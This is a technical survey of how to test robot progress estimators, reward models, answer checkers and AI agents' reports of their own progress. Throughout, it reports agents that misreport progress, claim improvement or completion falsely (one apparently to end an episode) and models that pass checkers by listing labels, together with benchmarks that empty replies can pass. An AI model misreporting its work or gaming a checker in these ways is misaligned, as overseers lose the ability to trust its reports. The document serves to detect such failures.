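A collection of successful demonstrations leaves most of an estimator's possible errors undetected. Each of the following additions makes a different shortcut fail:

- Failed attempts that last about as long as the successful ones, since otherwise duration alone could separate them.
- Stalls, during which the robot moves or the coding agent edits files without advancing the task.
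- Dropped objects, broken features and other setbacks, with and without a recovery.
- Final states that only look complete, such as an application that displays correctly but does not respond to input.
- Successful recordings paired with an instruction for a different task.

Robot datasets contain few failures because researchers usually collected them to teach robots by example. Lee and colleagues started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, and turned successes into failures without filming anything new. In one method, a language model writes a different instruction for the same video. A recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. In the other, they cut the video off early and keep the original instruction. They also used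 RoboArena, in which human evaluators had scored real attempts by robot policies from 0 to 100.

A person confirmed that the label matched the video for each of the 2,831 recordings in the test set, and Lee and colleagues discarded any example that failed this check. These labels are more reliable than purely automatic ones. But a person confirming a proposed score judges less independently than one choosing a score unaided, and discarding doubtful cases may make the test easier than real use.

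The best of 22 models, RoboReward 8B, had a mean error of 0.67 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. On the 1,000 RoboArena recordings, the three models' errors were 0.77, 0.86 and 1.03, respectively. Errors also varied widely between settings, with GPT-5's ranging from 0.28 on one subset to 1.37 on another. If the five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have a mean error of 1.2, lower than the 1.49 and 1.61 of the two lowest-ranked models.

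The value of artificial failures is less clear than the overall ranking suggests. When Lee and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model without them, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark but barely changed on RoboArena (from 0.81 to 0.80). They conclude that artificial failures teach the model to handle more robots and scenes. But most of the benchmark outside RoboArena consists of demonstrations and failures produced by the same two methods, so the model may have done better partly because it had trained on similar examples. Developers should report results on natural and artificial failures separately.

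Lee and colleagues also checked whether reward models with lower error on recordings led to better training. Across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy correlated with the success of the policy trained on it, with a coefficient of 0.83. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward 8B raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5 to 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the less accurate Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75 per cent for human rewards. These results support testing reward models on recordings, but the robot experiment covered two tasks with 20 trials per result, and it doesn't show how low the error needs to be.

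### Labelling setbacks and recoveries

A score for the final state does not show when a robot lost progress. The Video Progress Benchmark in *HELP* contains 3,515 recordings with progress labels at selected moments and interpolated values between them. The labels can be negative if the robot has made things worse than at the start. Zhai and colleagues divide the recordings by whether the attempt was expert or non-expert, and by whether the task appears in the training data of their own model, VLAC-CUT.

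| Estimator | Error, expert attempts | Error, non-expert attempts | Average precision on declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-CUT | 6.4 | 9.6 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordered frames | 8.9 | 17.9 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.5, ordered frames | 10.0 | 15.4 | 16.0% |

The two error columns cover tasks in the training data, and the last column covers all tasks. Gemini's error doubles on non-expert attempts. VLAC-CUT does better, but its ranking of declines is still far from reliable. It also has an advantage because Zhai and colleagues trained it on labels from the same annotation scheme as the test labels. Progress has no natural unit, so grasping a beaker could count as 20 or 30 per cent of a task, and part of an estimator's measured error may come from using a different scale from the labels.

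The benchmark's results on final states show why a method's accuracy should be compared with that of always giving the same answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash with ordered frames classified 86.7 per cent of final states correctly, and VLAC-CUT 84.3 per cent. The published accuracies and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that 82 to 83 per cent of the recordings ended in success. A program that always answered "success" would therefore have been more accurate than nine of the twelve methods tested. Converting scores into yes-or-no answers may have lowered the accuracy of some of those nine.

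The same figures imply that Gemini recognised only 27 to 29 per cent of the unsuccessful endings, while VLAC-CUT recognised about 70 per cent. Gemini has the higher accuracy, but its Youden's J is about 0.27, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for VLAC-CUT. VLAC-CUT would be much better for deciding when to stop a robot.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, used a more mechanical way to label progress. Their dataset contains 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. The annotations mark where each stage begins and ends, and which frames contain errors such as an empty grasp. A formula then computes the progress values. Each stage is worth a fixed amount, and progress rises steadily during it. In an error that lasts $L$ frames, progress falls in each frame by

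$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising and $v$ is its value just before the error. Afterwards it rises again, fast enough to reach the stage's full value at the end of the stage.

For example, if a stage lasts 100 frames and covers progress from 25 to 50 per cent, the label initially rises by 0.25 points per frame and reaches 35 per cent after 40 frames. If the robot then drops the bottle and the error lasts 20 frames, the label falls to 30 per cent, then rises by 0.5 points per frame over the remaining 40. The label falls by 5 points whether the bottle landed beside the gripper or rolled back to where it started. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasted and how fast progress had been rising, not on how much work was lost. The labels are therefore good evidence of when a setback happened, but much weaker evidence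 of its size.

Since VOC would penalise an estimator for correctly reporting lost progress, Wang and colleagues compute the rank correlation with these labels instead of with time. Their estimator outputs a probability for each possible progress value. To turn these into one number, they tried taking the median and following the peak nearest to the previous estimate. On the parcel task, where 1 of 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the two methods had almost the same mean error, 1.09 and 1.10 points. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 recordings contained a mistake, the error was 6.04 points with the median and 3.31 with the nearest peak. Testing on the parcel task alone would not have revealed this difference. Every recording in the dataset ends in success, so none of these results shows whether the estimator would recognise a failure.

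The most cautious labels record only the direction of change. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that everyone can agree that a robot loses progress when it drops a cup, even though nobody can say how much progress remains. They curated about 100,000 raw recordings of real robots and labelled four kinds of event: a temporary stall, a setback followed by recovery, a lack of any further progress, and a setback without recovery. Each label identifies a reference moment and the moments that should score lower or about the same.

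GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the recordings in two passes, people labelled them without seeing its answers, and a third party reviewed disagreements. On 8,146 RoboArena recordings, the model and the people chose the same main category 87.56 per cent of the time. They could still have made the same mistakes, and with so few categories they would sometimes agree by chance. The figure is also weak evidence that they marked the same frames.

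Nie and colleagues used these comparisons for training, but they can serve equally well as a test if the developer counts how many the estimator orders correctly. Recoveries and drops should be counted separately, because an estimator that only tracks elapsed time would get every recovery right and every drop wrong. Averaged over 40 simulated tasks, a policy trained with shaping rewards from Nie and colleagues' estimator succeeded 18.16 percentage points more often than one trained only on the task's final reward, which is evidence that such labels are useful.

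### When the current image is not enough

When moments that look alike differ in progress, the smallest possible error of an estimator that receives only the current image can be calculated. If a robot must press a button eight times, the scene after the first press can look the same as the scene after the seventh, when progress is 12.5 and 87.5 per cent. Both get the same value $v$. Since

$$|v - 12.5| + |v - 87.5| \ge 75$$

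its average error over the two moments is at least 37.5 points, however capable the model is. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, generalise this argument and add two other situations. A fact that matters may have gone out of view, such as the mat from which the robot took a block, or the image may not show which steps of a fixed sequence the robot has already finished.

They selected 24 tasks with these properties, took five recordings of each, and marked 552 steps by hand. They then ran each of five estimators on the recordings twice, once with the instruction for the whole task and once with a handwritten instruction for the current step. With the whole-task instruction, the mean error was between 15.6 and 31.0 points, even though some estimators had access to the entire history. One estimator gave nearly the same value for all eight button presses. With the step instructions,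 the errors fell by 77 to 82 per cent, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimators can estimate progress well when given their position in the task. But the handwritten context also included the true start and end of each step, and placed each estimate at the step's true position in the task. The recordings average 4.6 steps, so a step covers about 22 points. If steps are equally large and progress within them is steady, a program that always answered "halfway through the current step" would have an average error of about 5.4 points. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the step information, with little contribution from the video.

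A second, more informative version of the test keeps the handwritten instructions and step boundaries but starts each step from the value at which the estimator ended the previous one. Error then fell by 70 per cent for both Robo-Dopamine and TOPReward, 55 per cent for RoboMeter, 30 per cent for VLAC and only 7 per cent for ProgressLM. Zhang and colleagues also built a system in which general-purpose models identify the current step and check when it is finished, with no handwritten context. This reduced RoboMeter's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points, which is better evidence that missing context caused much of its error.

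They also altered 15 recordings so that the instruction and the video no longer matched. When the video stopped early, TOPReward's estimates were off by an average of 50.3 points and RoboMeter's by 32.7. The comparison had rescaled TOPReward's scores within each video, so its curve had to reach 100 even though the robot had not finished. Robo-Dopamine received the video's last frame as its goal image, which likewise treats any ending as completion. Both choices rely on the end of the recording, which isn't available while a robot is working.

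With instructions from an unrelated domain, the correct progress was zero throughout, and VLAC's error was exactly zero. With the matching instructions, however, its estimates also ended far below zero, at −63.8. Results on wrong instructions can therefore be interpreted only alongside results on the right ones.

### A test procedure

The recordings should show the agent both succeeding and failing at every task, with enough of the stalls, setbacks, recoveries and misleading endings listed above to report results for each separately. Frames from one recording resemble each other, so the sample size is the number of recordings, not frames. For example, if an estimator accepts 5 of 50 failed attempts as successes, the 95 per cent interval for its false-positive rate is about 4 to 21 per cent. The final test should exclude recordings used to choose a prompt or threshold.

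For a coding agent, labeling can be nearly automatic. The developer restores each saved version of the code and runs the hidden test suite on it, which gives the number of working features at every commit, including features the agent later broke. For a robot, two people should mark the stages and setbacks independently, and the developer should report how often they agree. If the labelers can't put a number on how much progress a setback undid, they can record which of two moments was further along.

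The estimator must then process each recording as it would in use, with the same model and prompt format and, at each point, only the information available so far. Small changes in format can greatly affect the results. Chen and colleagues found that putting TOPReward's question in the standard format for chat messages lowered its mean VOC on three sets of recordings from 0.95 to 0.50. Zhai and colleagues measured a VOC of only about 0.29 for TOPReward on expert recordings, far below the results in its own paper. Differences in model, data or format could all have contributed.

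No single metric covers everything that a progress estimate should do, so a report needs at least these four:

- the mean absolute error, for the level of the estimates;
- the rank correlation with labelled progress within each attempt, for their order;
- the average precision on declines, or the share of labelled setbacks that the estimator orders correctly;
- the false-positive and false-negative rates for completion, with Youden's J.

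For attempts with steady progress, the developer can add VOC to compare the results with published ones. The developer should also compute every metric for three simple baselines.

| Baseline | What it returns | Where it can look good | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time elapsed divided by the usual duration, up to 100% | VOC, steady successes | Stalls, setbacks, failures |
| Constant | The median progress value, or the most common outcome | Accuracy when most attempts succeed | J of 0, no ranking of moments |
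| Final frame only | A model's score for the last image and the instruction | Tasks whose result is visible at the end | Repeated actions, facts no longer in view |

For estimates made during the attempt, the third baseline becomes a model that receives only the current image. An estimator used for supervision should outperform the elapsed-time baseline on setbacks, and one used for stopping should have a higher J than the final-frame model. If the stopping estimator only matches the final-frame model, either it doesn't use the earlier frames or the recordings can be judged without them. Testing on tasks with repeated actions can show which explanation is right.

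## Testing what agents report about their own progress

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues examined the stopping rules of 17 agent frameworks, the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its actions. In 13 of them, the loop stops on a signal from the model. Some look for a fixed phrase in the model's text, and others give the model a tool for declaring the task finished. In the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so any plain message to the user also counts as declaring the work finished. Three frameworks rely on recorded state or counters, and the documentation of the remaining one does not make the stopping rule clear. Wang and colleagues chose well-known frameworks rather than a random sample, so the count is weak evidence about agent software in general.

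### Deriving the correct report

To test a self-report, a developer needs to know what the agent should have reported at that moment. Wang and colleagues worked this out for the telephone and internet faults in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They added one instruction telling the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming one of four stages of the task: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed.

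For each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and derived the correct stage from the resulting state before looking at the agent's tag. The state cannot show whether an agent still needs information or is ready to act, so they accepted either tag as correct before the first change to the environment.

Even a mechanical rule like this one needs checking. In 20 of the tasks, the agent has to transfer the customer to a human. An early version of the rule did not check for the transfer, so it marked these tasks as complete from the first turn until an audit revealed the mistake.

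An agent may also give no report, or one that software cannot read. Suppose the coding agent in the ten-feature job has to state the number of working features at 100 checkpoints, and the developer runs the hidden test suite at each one. The agent calls another tool instead of reporting at 30 checkpoints, replies without a number at 20, and gives the number in a form the software cannot read at 10. Of the 40 readable reports, 30 are correct. The software therefore receives a correct report at 30 per cent of checkpoints, although 75 per cent of the readable reports are correct. A more tolerant parser (the code that extracts the report) could read the 10 malformed reports, but it would not correct the 10 wrong ones.

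### Before, during and after the work

Wang and colleagues ran 11 models on all 114 telecom tasks. Seven of the models reported their progress at 93 to 100 per cent of checkpoints. The other four reported at 10 per cent or fewer, which is too few to judge their accuracy. The table gives the share of checkpoints with a correct report for each of the seven.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
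|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting stripped | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting stripped | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, a data format, so the original parser could not find the tags inside and the model scored zero at every stage. With the wrapper removed, the model that had appeared to be the worst was the most accurate mid-task. The original score alone would mislead a developer about the model, but it would correctly show how the model would perform in a product that used the same parser.

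When the older models misreported their progress mid-task, they usually named a stage that the task had already left. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, such reports made up 82 to 90 per cent of the readable but wrong ones, and the other 10 to 18 per cent were premature claims of completion. For GPT-4.1, this implies that between 9 and 17 per cent of its mid-task reports would have stopped an unfinished job. Asking again would not have helped much, because every mid-task report was wrong in two thirds of GPT-4.1's attempts with at least two mid-task checkpoints.

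GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. It never reported completion too early, but it often missed it, and all of its errors after completion were reports of an earlier stage. It did not report completion at any of the 18 checkpoints after a transfer to a human, or at any of 42 others where the fault was fixed but the customer had not yet said so. All 65 of its correct completion reports came from the remaining 75 checkpoints. The model may have counted a task as completed only when the customer's problem was solved and the customer agreed that it was, which is a defensible reading for a service agent. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern on 106 of the tasks, with 94.7 per cent of its reports correct mid-task and 63.6 per cent correct after completion. In a separate set of scripted conversations, it was correct at 98.8 per cent of checkpoints after completion, so how often it missed completion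 depended on the setting.

The comparison of the four OpenAI models does not isolate the effect of model generation, although errors appear to shift steadily from one kind to the other across them. The models' reasoning settings differed, and Wang and colleagues replaced the model that played the customer between the earlier and later runs. That replacement could have affected completion reports if agents wait for the customer to confirm. The completion figures also rest on fewer checkpoints, only 36 for GPT-4.1.

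Whether an agent completes a task is separate from whether it reports its progress accurately. One GPT-5.5 attempt succeeded even though both of its mid-task reports named the wrong stage. Grading only the final result would have missed these errors, and a developer using the reports to control the run would have had no warning that they were wrong.

### Missing reports

Natural conversations have few checkpoints where an experimenter might want them, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. The scripts fixed everything up to the checkpoint, including the agent's earlier turns. Seven models reported their progress correctly in 0 to 34.5 per cent of cases after the first of two steps, compared with 54.4 to 97.9 per cent after the task was finished.

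Most failures here were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report, and few were wrong values. Telling the models the correct stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap in the six models with a clear gap, so not knowing the stage is unlikely to be the main cause. A reminder at the end of the conversation cut omissions at the two checkpoints before pending actions from 25.4 to 16.6 per cent, but the share of tool calls was almost unchanged, at 48.1 per cent without the reminder and 49.7 per cent with it. For some users, an agent that skips the report and goes straight on to notify the participants is doing its job, and the missing report is a problem only for software that waits for one.

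Models complied much more often when they had to report only once, at the end. Nine models complied at 99.0 per cent of checkpoints when told to add a completion mark only to the final reply, compared with 57.4 per cent for the stage tag.

Agents in simulated physical environments also fail to stop after reaching the goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) compares the state of the environment with the agent's closing report. InternVL3.5-38B, an open vision-language model, reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported success and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only 4 episodes. The paper also found that some agents reported success without having made any progress. Such an agent may have misjudged the scene, or it may have reported success just to end the episode, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

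Missing reports can do more damage than false ones if the software depends on them. Wang and colleagues ran eight models through the scripted scenarios to the end under different stopping rules. When the software required a stage tag to continue, the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower than when it stopped after any reply without a tool call. Under the tag rule, missing tags ended 22.7 per cent of runs, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6 per cent. Agents under the tag rule also had extra instructions to follow, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference in completion rates. Under the other rule, 45.5 per cent of runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted.

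### When the report changes and the task does not

A report that measures the state of a task should not change unless the state does. Wang and colleagues tested this on nine models, using conversations in which one step remained. They compared these with a changed version in which the tool for that step was no longer available and another system was responsible for it. The step was undone in both versions, so "completed" was false in both, but the share of checkpoints with a false claim of completion rose from 6.2 per cent in the original to 64.4 per cent in the changed version.

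The experiment changed two things at once, so the rise cannot be attributed to the missing tool alone. A follow-up with eight models varied the conditions separately, and most of them increased correct reporting in some models and reduced it in others. One plausible explanation is that many models report whether they have anything left to do, although the scripted instructions defined "completed" as the task being finished. An agent that cannot continue may be right to stop, but it is an error for the software to record that stop as success.

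Some software can record a blocked agent as finished. In OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to finished, even though the framework has a separate status for stuck runs. A test of self-reports should therefore include attempts in which the agent is blocked, and the report format should let the agent say so.

### A claim that the agent makes every time

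*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied an agent that repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors, and the number who signed up depended on page size, text length, the number of sign-up steps and whether the site had a clear call-to-action button. The agent could not see this number and had no network connection to the simulator. In each cycle, it proposed one change and said whether the change was an improvement.

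It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 30 of them (56 per cent) sign-ups fell or stayed the same. Bayes' rule shows what the claim is worth:

$$P(\text{improved} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{improved})\,P(\text{improved})}{P(\text{claim})} = \frac{1 \times 24/54}{1} \approx 0.44$$

The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, whether or not there was one, so its claims gave no evidence of improvement. The probability of improvement given a claim is just the base rate of 24/54, or 44 per cent, and both Youden's J and the mutual information between claims and improvement are 0. If the agent had withheld its claim in half of the 30 unsuccessful cycles, a claim would have raised the probability of improvement to 24/39, or 62 per cent.

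The agent made its claims before anyone measured the effect, which makes them closer to predictions than to reports. It had been told to increase sign-ups, so it had little reason to propose a change it expected to fail. The result is therefore more relevant to using an agent's intentions as evidence than to cases where an agent runs a test and misreports the outcome.

An agent's claim that it has finished a task can be informative but still weak evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared such claims with database records in AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 per cent of failures came with a false claim of success. If half of all attempts succeed and every success comes with a claim, a claim raises the chance of success only from 50 to about 57 per cent.

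### Replacing the agent's judgement

Park and Choi used the same agent and task throughout but varied how each edit was accepted or rejected. In the first arrangement, the agent's own claim was enough for an edit to be accepted. In the second, a stronger model judged each edit after reading the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject any edit not supported by good evidence. In the third, an edit was accepted only if the simulator's count of sign-ups rose. Each arrangement ran three times, for six cycles each time, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

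| Who decides | Changes without gain accepted | Improvements accepted | Youden's J | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge model | 40% | 63% | 0.23 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside measurement | 0% | 100% | 1 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last row's verdicts are perfect by construction, because the same count is used both to reach them and to check them. The main finding is in the judge's row. The judge accepted nine changes, four of which lowered sign-ups. It did better than the agent's own claim, but its J comes from only 18 cycles. If the cycles were independent, an approximate 95 per cent interval would run from −0.2 to 0.7, so the judge may have been unable to tell good changes from bad ones.

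In one run where the agent judged its own work, almost any sensible change helped early on, but later changes could do harm while looking just as sensible. The first three changes removed steps from the sign-up process and added a clear button, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email field to the front page. These are common recommendations for such sites, but each change lowered the count, and the run ended at 91 sign-ups.

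One objection is that the simulator's formula guaranteed the judge's failure, since careful reading cannot reveal how simulated visitors respond to a longer page. Park and Choi answer that real websites are similar, because controlled experiments often show that ideas experts favour have no effect or a negative one. They claim only that the gap exists, not that it would be this large elsewhere. The simulator's measure was also flawed. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose by 7 and the simulator counted an improvement. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and a site's owner might well agree.

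In a control task, by contrast, the site had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in its files, including an email field, exactly three steps and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge made no errors. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17 per cent of the changes it accepted had brought no gain. The agent's own claims were no more reliable than before, since half of the changes accepted on the basis of those claims met no further requirement. A judge that reads the agent's work can therefore be enough if the work contains the evidence and the judge sees all of the work.

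Park and Choi also tried an outside evaluator that told the agent whether it had accepted the change but withheld the numbers. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. So most of the benefit seems to come from refusing bad changes, and much less from teaching the agent what visitors respond to.

These results come from a pilot with one agent model, one judge model, one open-ended task and three runs per arrangement. Park and Choi had earlier drafted a narrower definition of error, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. Under that definition all three arrangements have an error rate of zero, because every bad change that the first two accepted did harm. The broader definition is more sensible, but they adopted it after drafting the narrower one.

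### Estimates made with hindsight

Many agents report their progress as a percentage instead of a yes or no. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tested whether making such estimates helps the agent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, asking for an estimate before each action lowered the success rate of a DeepSeek model from 57.4 to 53.5 per cent and that of GPT-5.1 from 42.8 to 36.3 per cent. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80 per cent because it mistook an available colour for one it had selected.

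The success rates rose to 59.6 and 47.3 per cent when the agent also saw examples from past attempts that included progress estimates the same model had written after learning the outcome. When the examples had random percentages and invented reasons instead, the rates were 57.8 and 45.3 per cent. The hindsight estimates therefore added about 2 points, a small difference for 256 tasks and two runs.

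Ma and colleagues' training method, RePro, has the agent estimate its progress while it works, then reassess every step once it has the full record and the result. They measured how much higher the estimates were, step by step, in successful attempts than in failed ones. For estimates that ordinary trained agents made during the task, the gap was 1.9, 1.1 and 0.0 percentage points in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For RePro's retrospective estimates, the gap was 6.4, 31.6 and 19.3 points at the same model sizes.

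The ordinary estimates resembled two of the simple baselines for progress estimators, a clock and a constant. The smallest model's estimates rose almost in a straight line with time, whether the attempt failed or succeeded, while the largest model's barely changed during most of the attempt. RePro's estimates fell by more than 10 points at some step in 31 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter model's failed attempts, but in almost none of its successful ones.

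However, much of RePro's advantage on this measure comes from how the estimates were made and calculated. The agent knew the outcome when it reassessed its steps, and it was told that the last step of a success should be near 100. The calculation also extended short attempts to 15 steps by repeating their last estimate, so the final estimate in a five-step success counts for 11 of the 15 steps. The comparison shows that the retrospective estimates reflect the outcome, but it doesn't show that an agent can tell during the task whether it will succeed.

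Retrospective estimates can still be useful in training, where the outcome is known before the update. When RePro included them in the reward, average success on WebShop was 5.8 to 11.6 points higher than for agents that only had to state their progress. A version with the same preparatory training but no progress reward peaked 4.7 to 6.6 points lower than RePro. Rewarding estimates made during the task instead raised success by about 3 points for the two smaller models but lowered it by 4 for the largest. The retrospective estimates were not always correct. One agent bought a casual T-shirt instead of a dress shirt and rated its progress at 100 per cent.

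### When to rely on a self-report

The safest use of a completion claim is to trigger a check. When the coding agent reports that all ten features work, the software can run the hidden suite and send the agent back to work if any test fails. A false claim then leads to an extra test run instead of ending the job early. Because some agents never announce that they have finished, the software should also run the check at fixed intervals. Repeated checks give the agent more chances to learn what the suite tests, so the software should return only the detail the agent needs to continue.

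Developers who let an agent's report end a run unchecked need error rates measured with the same model, instructions and parser. They need separate rates for late and early reports because the consequences differ. GPT-6 Astra's late reports would waste some turns, whereas GPT-4.1's early ones would leave customers with a broken connection. Astra made no early claims at 726 mid-task checkpoints, which is encouraging, but those checkpoints come from at most 114 attempts. Even with 114 independent attempts and no early claims, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent of attempts, at 95 per cent confidence. Astra's reports are also untested when a tool is withdrawn, because it was not among the nine models in that experiment.

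An agent cannot reliably report success that depends on something it cannot observe, such as how future customers will respond, however the question is worded. A report of specific facts is more useful than a percentage when the agent can observe the result. In the telecom case, the agent declared success on a connection that was too slow. A required field for the measured speed would have let a one-line rule compare that speed with the task's minimum, provided that the software filled in the field from the speed test and not from the agent's text.

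## Testing whether the signal can rise without the work being done

Recordings contain only what past agents did, so the developer has to create the missing cases by changing one thing at a time, then check whether the score responds as it should.

| Test | What the developer does | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Scores an agent that takes no action | It is the lowest possible |
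| Change the presentation | Alters wording, format or length but not the work | It stays the same |
| Damage the work | Breaks part of the work but keeps the presentation | It falls |
| List write access | Lists everything that the score reads and marks what the agent can alter | The agent can affect it only through the work |

None of these tests requires training a policy, so a developer can run all of them before using a signal as a reward.

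### An agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark with the telecom tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35 per cent passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. The empty-response agent would also pass 6 per cent of the retail tasks.

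The empty responses passed because some simulated customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The checker compares the final database with the correct one, which in these cases is unchanged, so an agent that looked up the rules and refused passes just like an agent that never read the message. The check of the final state is accurate, but a pass isn't evidence that the agent can apply the rules.

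Without this baseline, the scores of real agents are hard to interpret. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results on 50 airline tasks, with 56 per cent for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30 per cent for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and 20 per cent for o3. GPT-5 and o3 scored below the agent that did nothing, although the results come from two papers with different set-ups. If 19 of the 50 tasks require no change, an agent that scored 56 per cent (28 tasks) could have passed anywhere from 9 to 28 of the other 31, or 29 to 90 per cent of them. Reporting possible and impossible tasks separately removes this ambiguity.

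Other trivial agents expose other faults. In 2 per cent of the airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of the retail tasks, the checker only looked for the required text somewhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by returning the whole database. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a judge model accepted an empty reply where the correct answer was that the task had no solution. Results collected by Gupta and Joshi show that judge models often accepted replies containing only a symbol or a stock opening. The average false-positive rate on such replies was 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. A useful set of baselines therefore includes an empty reply, a reply that lists everything and a fixed phrase that suits any task.

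A checker that rejects everything would pass the do-nothing test, so the developer should also confirm that a known correct solution gets full marks. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the measured success of the leading open-source agent on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

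### Changing the presentation

A rule-based answer checker compares the agent's answer with a stored reference after some standard clean-up. The programmer has to foresee every correct way of writing the answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5, because the checker rejects any form its rules do not cover. Wrong answers seldom match the reference by accident, so these checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work.

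The figures that Gupta and Joshi collected fit this explanation. On mathematics problems, at least 99 per cent of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they rejected 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers. In another audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers graded the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference answer. One accepted 95.2 per cent of them and another only 53.8 per cent.

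An audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected found that 38.5 per cent were correct. This figure differs from the false-negative rate, which also depends on how many correct answers the checkers accepted.

Judge models tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. They can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but they have to estimate from the text whether the work is right, and a wrong answer can have the same tone and structure as a correct one. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge model in the same study accepted a third of the wrong answers.

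There are exceptions in both directions:

- One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.
- A checker for logic puzzles tested only the predicted labels, so models could pass by listing labels without finding the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles.
- The reward model AceMath-7B-RM mostly rejects correct work, as its error rates showed.
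- Software tests follow fixed rules but often accept wrong programs, because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour. When researchers expanded the tests of the benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, the measured success of models fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker's errors are false positives or false negatives depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. A developer should therefore apply the presentation test to both correct and failed work. Rewriting correct work in unusual but equivalent forms reveals false negatives, and making failed work longer, neater or more confident reveals false positives. The share of verdicts that change is more informative than the average change in score, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average.

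### Damaging the work

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied the damage test to eight open reward models, using 1,203 pairs of answers. For 784 pairs covering law, policy and compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to include one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The damaged answers were on average only 1 per cent longer, so the reward models could hardly have identified them by length. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

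On the 967 pairs set aside for testing, the reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models were not reliably better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than models with 3 and 8 billion. Accuracy was much lower for some kinds of flaw. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the sound answer in only 21.4 per cent of pairs when the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, but in 98.6 per cent of pairs for another kind of flaw. Training against this model would probably teach a policy to leave out caveats. Developers should therefore report results for each kind of flaw separately.

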